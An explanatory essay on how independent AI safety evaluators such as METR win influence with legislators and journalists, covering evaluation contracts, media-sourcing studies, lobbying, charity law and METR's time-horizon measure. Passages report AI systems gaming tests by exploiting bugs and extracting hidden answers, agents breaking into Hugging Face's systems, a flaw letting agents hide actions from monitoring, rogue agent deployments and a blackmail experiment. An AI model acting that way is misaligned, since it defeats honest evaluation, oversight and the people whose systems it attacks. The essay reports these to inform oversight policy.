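# How independent AI safety auditors gain influence with policymakers and the public

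## Who the evaluators are and what influence means

An AI safety evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's AI models or checks how the developer handles their risks. Evaluators examine the work of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models in the world. Developers also run their own safety tests and publish many of the results in a "system card", a document released with a new model. But a developer can lose money when its own tests turn out badly, and evaluators exist largely because of that conflict of interest. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to argue for outside auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports his argument that AI companies shouldn't be left to judge their own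 work.

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside checking (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). No law requires a developer to give any of them access; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. At the end of September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators therefore depend on developers' staff, officials, legislators, journalists and voters to act on their findings.

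### One evaluation, from contract to reader

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which lacks the usual safety filters and does not refuse requests. OpenAI also provided access to the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it generates before it answers), a setup guide, and answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy within METR. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

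METR then ran Sol through its standard set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies that the tasks disallowed, at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Marking them as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR published all three estimates and said that it did not trust any of them.

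METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The part of the evaluation that mattered most for safety therefore relied less on METR's own measurement than a casual reader would assume.

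Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR published the post on June 26. OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations the same day, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers a parallel test of the model's biology skills. OpenAI's staff could therefore consider METR's findings before the release, but the public could not read them until the day it happened.

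### Testing, reviewing, auditing, investigating

The Sol evaluation was a model test, the most common kind of work evaluators do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many topics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. In uplift studies, researchers measure whether people do a task better with the model than with an ordinary internet search. AISI estimated in 2024 that a light automated check takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while the deepest assessments can take several weeks.

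Evaluators often get less time than they need. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Reviewing a risk report resembles refereeing a scientific paper. The developer writes its argument that a danger is under control, and the evaluator looks for flaws in it. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, including in March 2026, when it reviewed the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The evaluator may run no new tests, and the developer has already chosen which argument to make.

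An audit is more demanding because it checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and requires access to non-public information. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of safety and security claims, together with evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. Journalists and officials often use the word for any outside test. METR has objected to that, writing that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform release decisions, and in OpenAI's case it never saw the final version of the model.

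The closest thing to a company audit so far is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR calls a pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was new, but they could redact their own non-public information. Any of them could also have dropped out silently before approving the use of that information. There was no agreed standard for METR to measure the companies against.

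Developers and evaluators differ somewhat on the purpose of outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes them as a complement to internal assessments that can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". AISI wanted outside evaluators to verify companies' claims and push the companies towards better safety work, though it thought the science was too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

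Incident investigations aim mainly to explain why something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks a proper one needs: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The first large one was shorter. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. There were so many that the researchers had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000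 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement.

### The organisations

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, quit OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher there. She thought a neutral outside body should develop tests, and she told TIME that she had been among the company's most openly critical employees and was "not very good at navigating political things". She started the project alone, as ARC Evals, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It became independent as METR in December 2023 and had 20 employees a few months later. The project's first question was whether a model could copy itself to new computers and earn the money to keep running. METR is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts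 of free model access.

Apollo Research (2026) works on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 it announced plans to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to set up a separate team to build safety products. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that makes open-source tools for examining AI systems. Its founders wrote that the companies building these systems "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. It asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs but accepts no funding that depends on the results.

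Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and its staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Governments also run their own institutes, such as AISI.

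People often describe the nonprofits as politically unaffiliated, meaning that they support no party or candidate and usually do not campaign for a particular bill. They may still work with governments. METR lists AISI among its funders, earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST. The nonprofits also have opinions about policy. METR argues that periodic outside assessment should spread throughout the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on the board of Apollo Research and leads a separate nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations. A sceptical legislator may not care much about the difference between backing a policy and backing a bill.

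### What counts as influence

Influence is easy to claim, so it helps to define it by things an outsider can check. A finding can reach any of four steps.

1. People outside the field notice it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) is a small example, from a trade publication, about five weeks after METR's post.
2. Someone with a stake in the matter cites it, in a system card, a hearing or a government paper. OpenAI described METR's early testing of GPT-4 in that model's system card, though by METR's account nobody had formally expected the work to affect the release.
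3. Someone acts on it, which means doing something that they would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard. METR says that many developers have adopted policies built on an idea it helped to prototype: tying the strength of safeguards to measured capabilities. That is METR's own account, and it concerns a method more than a finding.
4. A legislature or regulator writes it into rules. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a European Commission contract to build biological tests, among them its own test of virology skills, into the Commission's framework for assessing models under the AI Act. This comes close, although again it is the method that gets adopted.

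A finding does not have to pass through the steps in order. METR gave each company in its pilot a private report, and a company could fix a problem based on its report without any outsider hearing of it. Action is the hardest step to prove. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies that included testing whether models can replicate themselves, the danger METR had started with. TIME noted the overlap, but it does not show that METR caused the commitment, because officials may already have had the same worry.

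*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) studies how environmental and development science affects policy, and argues that it needs three qualities to do so. Credibility means that the evidence and reasoning are technically sound. Salience means that the information bears on a decision somebody faces. Legitimacy means that the people affected see the process behind the information as fair, unbiased and respectful of their interests.

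METR's time-horizon result for Sol is credible but mostly lacks the other two qualities. It is credible because METR showed how much the number changed with the scoring rule and endorsed none of the resulting figures. It had little salience outside OpenAI because the release was already under way, and it is hard to name an official in June 2026 whose decision depended on whether the horizon was 11 hours or 270. SecureBio had a more salient result for the same model. After the limited release, it found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best-performing models refuse more than 90%. Readers can easily see from this what should be fixed before more people get access.

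Legitimacy is weak here because OpenAI had the power to approve the text. METR may well be right that the review changed nothing important, but readers can't check this, and METR warned against treating the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

Cash and colleagues also argued that attempts to raise one of these qualities usually lower another. Evaluators face this tradeoff because they need access to produce a credible finding about an unreleased model, and the developer that grants access also sets terms that make the finding look less fair. The tradeoff is not fixed, though. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained deeper access than before and the companies had no veto over publication, but METR had to let any of them withdraw quietly.

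## Why evaluators are often missing from public debate

An evaluator's findings can change a decision only if someone with power over a developer hears about them. Few such people seem to have been listening until the summer of 2026. In October, CNBC (2026) wrote that independent evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry only two months earlier. Nobody seems to have counted how often legislators and reporters overlooked evaluators.

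### Who testifies and who gets quoted

The best count of witnesses in Congress, from Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), covers only six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts 21 witnesses and describes them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but also puts industry at "ten of sixteen" participants, so the exact share is unclear. Leach sorted the witnesses into industry, academia, media, government and civil society, which would not distinguish a nonprofit evaluator from other civil society witnesses.

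A much larger dataset, *C-QUERI* (2025), covers 69,149 witnesses from 16,130 congressional hearings, but it stops in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. For 2025 and 2026 there are only individual examples. Congressional committees held four AI hearings in one week of September 2025. At one, on whether federal law should override state AI laws, the Republicans' three witnesses came from two think tanks and a university, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

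Lawmakers can also discuss evaluation without an evaluator present. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China where Representative Neal Dunn mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers, and Representative Ro Khanna raised the importance of third-party verification. Anthropic had run the blackmail experiment itself, so the safety finding Dunn mentioned came from a developer.

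*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen with Philip Howard, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Nielsen later reported in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice as many as academia.

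A few years later, German newspapers quoted people from business and science more evenly. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, collected 905 articles from ten titles, published between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 people quoted on language models, 30% came from business and 30% from science. But among the 730 with some relevant expertise, about 41% knew how to build AI products and only about 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the technology works. The researchers concluded that the coverage had too few independent evaluations of what the technology does, which is roughly the gap that evaluators could fill. The classification is tentative because two coders working separately agreed less often than the usual standard requires.

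American figures look more lopsided. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Reporters tended to call industry sources "experts" and to present academics and nonprofit leaders as outsiders or sceptics. Barakat does not say how many articles were in the sample, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the percentages.

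None of these counts separates evaluators from other sources, and none covers the hearings or news of 2026. The claim that evaluators are missing is therefore partly an inference from the fact that industry makes up much of the sources counted and few of the rest are independent technical experts. "Missing" is also too strong for METR. TIME profiled it in March 2024, and Barack Obama had already named it in a statement on President Biden's executive order on AI.

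### A natural test in the autumn of 2026

The sudden attention in 2026 allows a rough comparison of the explanations. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and METR's investigators reported on it in late August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and the White House accord on outside auditors followed at the end of the month. By early October, METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that he had never seen an issue move so fast in 20 years of politics and policy.

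A cause that stayed the same through those months can't explain why attention rose, but it might explain why attention had been low for years, or why some evaluators got more of it than others.

### Staff, money and lobbying

METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported. The two figures are not quite comparable, since donors may pay out commitments over several years.

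Developers have far more people and money than evaluators, and they now spend more of that money in Washington. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods in the companies' filings. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts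 Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Older technology companies have lobbied at this level for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Lobbying filings exclude spending on advertising and elections. In June 2025, a Meta-funded group said it was spending seven figures on advertising to support a moratorium on state AI laws, Transformer reported.

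POGO estimates that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024, roughly half of what METR raised in six months. How the money is spent probably matters more than the amount. METR spends mainly on researchers and testing, while a developer's lobbying budget pays for people who know which congressional office is drafting which clause. OpenAI's lobbyists talked to Congress, the White House and two government departments about cybersecurity evaluations of advanced models and about frameworks for safety oversight, subjects on which METR or Irregular could speak from experience.

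Fathom's example suggests that a nonprofit can join the public debate if it employs people to do so. Fathom does policy work rather than model testing, and Freedman told CNBC that Fathom had helped draft language for a House bill that would have the government license private bodies to check developers. METR, by contrast, has to divide a small technical staff among many jobs. It sent two employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and one researcher to a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

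Evaluators' small size only partly explains their public profile in the autumn of 2026. METR received new funding before attention peaked, and probably received some of it before the July attack. But it still had fewer than 50 staff in October, when AI news covered it widely. A shortage of staff may limit what evaluators can do with attention more than it limits whether they get it.

### What charity law allows

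Many evaluators are nonprofits, and American law restricts the political activity of those that are charities. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity may not support or oppose a candidate for public office. It may lobby for or against legislation, but lobbying can't make up a "substantial part" of its activities. The tax code doesn't define "substantial", so a cautious board has a reason to keep lobbying well below any level that might count.

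A charity that chooses a fixed spending limit may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million a year. If METR spent as much in 2024 as it received in contributions, its limit would have been $225,000 plus 5% of $12.1 million, or about $830,000. It could have spent at most a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. Anthropic spent about two and a half times METR's full annual limit on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

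However, the fixed limit on lobbying doesn't cover the activities that evaluators are best at. A charity's nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly and doesn't directly urge readers to act. Technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing doesn't count either, so an evaluator can testify whenever it receives such a request. Charity law may explain why METR runs no advertising campaign, but it doesn't explain an evaluator's absence from a hearing.

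US charity law also can't account for the whole field, because commercial firms such as Irregular and government bodies such as AISI are not American charities. Congress passed the ban on campaigning in 1954 and the fixed limit on lobbying spending in 1976, so neither helps explain a change that took place over a few weeks in 2026.

### Who can evaluate at all

Many researchers can't run a serious evaluation in the first place. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and what to prioritise. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A researcher can have considerable design authority but almost no infrastructure authority.

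Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a 2025 international exercise that tested AI agents. Its staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In all three of the international network's published exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models.

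Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams often supplied data, language expertise and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the framework and the computers. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and because the study relied on public documents, it may have missed some work. Still, the finding matters for public debate because an evaluator who can't repeat a test, or continue it when a provider withdraws access, can tell a legislator little beyond a single result.

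Legal risk adds to the problem. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats. This has led to calls for a "safe harbour" that would legally protect good-faith testing. Their framework does not measure legal protection, so it can't show how unevenly countries provide it.

Unequal access predicts which evaluators will receive attention, though it predicts little about when attention will rise. Events in late 2026 are consistent with this. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November for embedded evaluations with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR had worked with OpenAI since GPT-4. An institute like Kenya's, with no documented record of running models in the joint exercises, would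 have been an unlikely choice.

Press research has a similar geographical bias. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the vast majority of media studies look only at American or British news. It is unknown how often newspapers in Nairobi or Delhi quote evaluators compared with those in New York.

### Findings that are hard to use or hard to see

Evaluators' findings also have to stay accurate when politicians and reporters repeat them. Leach noticed that senators often dropped the qualifications in what witnesses told them. For example, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Losing a caveat like that does a company little harm, but the caveat may be most of an evaluator's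 finding. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would mislead anyone who didn't also hear that METR trusted none of them.

Evaluators have good reasons to hedge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that testing gets less accurate as systems grow more complex, and called the result "a mess". Neither statement is easy to turn into an instruction for a regulator.

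The kind of finding evaluators published was part of what changed in 2026. METR's Hugging Face report carried many caveats, but it described a real attack with an identifiable victim. An October review by METR and Redwood also found something concrete, a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers can see why that is a problem without understanding confidence intervals. So the form of a finding probably affects how many people it reaches, and investigations may reach more people than measurements do.

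The same review shows how confidentiality limits what evaluators can say publicly. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own. They finished work on August 11, but the public heard about it about ten weeks later, on October 22. By then OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. When a finding first appears in a developer's system card, the developer chooses how to describe it, and a reporter may have no separate document to quote.

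Reporters can also have trouble finding people to talk to. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

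Confidentiality seems to have limited what the public learned from evaluators more than whether the public had heard of them. METR and Redwood said the summer's review gave them less freedom to disclose redactions than some earlier evaluations had, yet METR still became well known.

### Reporters follow disputes among the powerful

In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" the range of views in their stories to the range in mainstream government debate. When officials disagree about a policy, reporters cover both camps and quote outsiders who support either one. When officials agree, critics outside government get much less space, however good their evidence. Bennett developed the idea from New York Times coverage of American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s.

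A reporter on a deadline needs a reason to treat a source as relevant, and someone who can pass a law or release a model is obviously relevant. An evaluator that backs no bill or company doesn't represent a side in the debate, so a reporter may leave it out without being hostile to evaluators. Taking a side might make an evaluator easier to quote, but it could also make people trust it less.

Bennett's theory is about government and needs adjusting for AI. Politicians made up only about 12% of the people quoted in the German newspapers, far behind business. In AI news, company executives seem to play much of the role that officials play in Bennett's account, since their announcements and quarrels decide what counts as a story. The British finding that nearly 60% of articles followed industry news supports this. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* describes an earlier study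 of 30 years of American and British news with similar results. The ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and the press favoured experts from industry over those at universities.

However, only 145 people in the German sample appeared in more than one article, so reporters there did not simply return to the same few names. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was generally cautious but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Journalists evidently do look for balance, but a professor or a campaigner can provide it, often with a clearer quotation than an evaluator would give.

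Indexing, which predicts that evaluators will enter the news when powerful people start arguing about outside checks, fits the timing of 2026 better than the other explanations do. A simpler explanation is that the Hugging Face attack was a focusing event, a sudden and visible failure that put the problem on the political agenda by itself. Attention should then have surged in July, but evaluation remained what CNBC called a "sleepy corner" until about August, and the companies' pledges and the White House accord came in September. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the incidents gave executives and officials much of what they were arguing about, and METR published its own report on the attack before the pledges and the accord.

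The coverage also shows that evaluators can be discussed without being consulted much. CNBC quoted a computer scientist at Brown University and Freedman of Fathom on whether evaluators could stay independent of the companies. If Bennett's account is right, even this attention should fade once executives and officials stop arguing about outside checks, whatever the evaluators publish.

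## First view: stay neutral, publish measurements and correct errors in public

On this view, an evaluator should measure something everyone cares about, publish the result whoever it helps, support no bill or party, and admit its errors publicly. It can't control when a dispute will make reporters call, but it can make sure that people on both sides already use its numbers when one starts. METR comes closest to working this way, although it also does confidential work inside companies and argues for more outside assessment. Its time horizon measure is the best test of the view because probably no other evaluator's number has spread as widely.

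The argument is that people trust a source less when it wants a particular outcome. A senator who opposes AI regulation can easily dismiss a statistic from a group campaigning for it, but he will find it harder to dismiss one that his own allies quoted last month. METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes another reason to dismiss its results.

Publishing measurements of models that anyone can use also has a practical advantage, because the developer has less to redact. METR posts its results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with links to the analysis code and raw data. It says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, METR had deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had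 found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, because most AI tests give percentage scores, which are hard to relate to real work.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. The current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). When METR has no reliable human time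 for a task, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

These people are new to the task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner.

Next, METR runs the AI model on every task about six to eight times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

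METR then fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions, and it can be rearranged as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are two numbers chosen to match the model's results as closely as possible. The curve's steepness depends on β. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

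Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the half-hour tasks, t / h is 1/4, so p is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon but β = 2 would have an 80% horizon of one hour, so it would be more dependable on short tasks.

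Real results never fit this neatly, so a program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. METR groups similar tasks into "families" and gives each task in a large family less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time.

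People often misread the result. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

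The trend drew more attention than any single measurement. The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 reaching around 110 minutes. METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

### Who took up the number

Forecasters quickly adopted METR's time-horizon measure. AI 2027, a scenario about runaway AI progress from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, used a METR-style scale of task lengths for part of its forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, republishes the figures in *METR Time Horizons* with its own explanation of the method. AISI has used the time tasks take humans to track how fast models are improving at hacking.

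Developers now report results in similar terms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its researchers' real tasks by how many hours they would take a human and gives AI agents' success rate for each group. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Google DeepMind published a similar chart. OpenAI might have chosen this format without METR's example, but outsiders can compare a company's own results with an independent test more easily when both measure tasks in hours of human work.

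Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that AI will soon transform the world, made that comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

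Part of that gap was to be expected, because METR had already recognised that an expert might finish a task up to ten times faster than its hired professionals. For the newest models, Naam also converts scores on Epoch's general capability index into time horizons rather than using METR's own measurements. The conversion is a rule of thumb that may not hold for models more capable than those METR measured. His evidence is therefore stronger against the extrapolations than against the original measure.

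How Naam argues matters as much to the neutral view as what he concludes. He accepts the unit, starts from METR's chart, calls METR's staff competent and honest, and credits them with working to fix the gap he describes. He treats their measurements as careful work that others have read too much into. It's hard to imagine him writing the same about an organisation lobbying for a pause in AI development.

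### A result that enthusiasts did not want

In July 2025, four months after the time horizon paper, METR published a trial with contrasting results. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they worked on and knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

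The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they used it (confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

Randomising by task makes this stronger evidence than a survey, because each developer serves as their own comparison. But the study covered only 16 people, working on code they already knew, where an assistant has least to add. METR warned at the time that the finding might not apply to other developers or to later tools, but sceptics of AI still quoted it widely.

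The trial and the time horizon can both be right because they used different kinds of tasks. METR's test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while the trial's tasks depended on years of knowledge about a particular project and had to satisfy its other maintainers. Together, the results suggest that AI was more skilled at clean tasks than it was useful on messy ones. The time-horizon chart could alarm people about fast progress, and the trial could reassure them. METR published both, which suggests it wasn't choosing results to provoke either reaction.

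METR has since moved away from the result. It began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the design was becoming unreliable, because some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. Developers returning from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, and both intervals included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, since the missing tasks were likely the ones where AI helped most, but it called the evidence weak.

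METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, tries to get around the problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, but it can only compare one model with another on a single task. METR itself has replaced its earlier figure of a 19% slowdown, so that figure is out of date as a description of today's tools.

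### Correcting the record

In early March 2026 METR announced that it had been calculating time horizons wrongly. Its program had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than the 50% horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and makes the model look better. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR listed the correction, with its date, on its public results page.

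A METR researcher then looked for other weak spots and published them on March 20. The main example was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because it had the highest score at the time, about 12 hours. Most of the reasonable changes would have lowered recent scores.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Different choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
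| Other reasonable curve shapes | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
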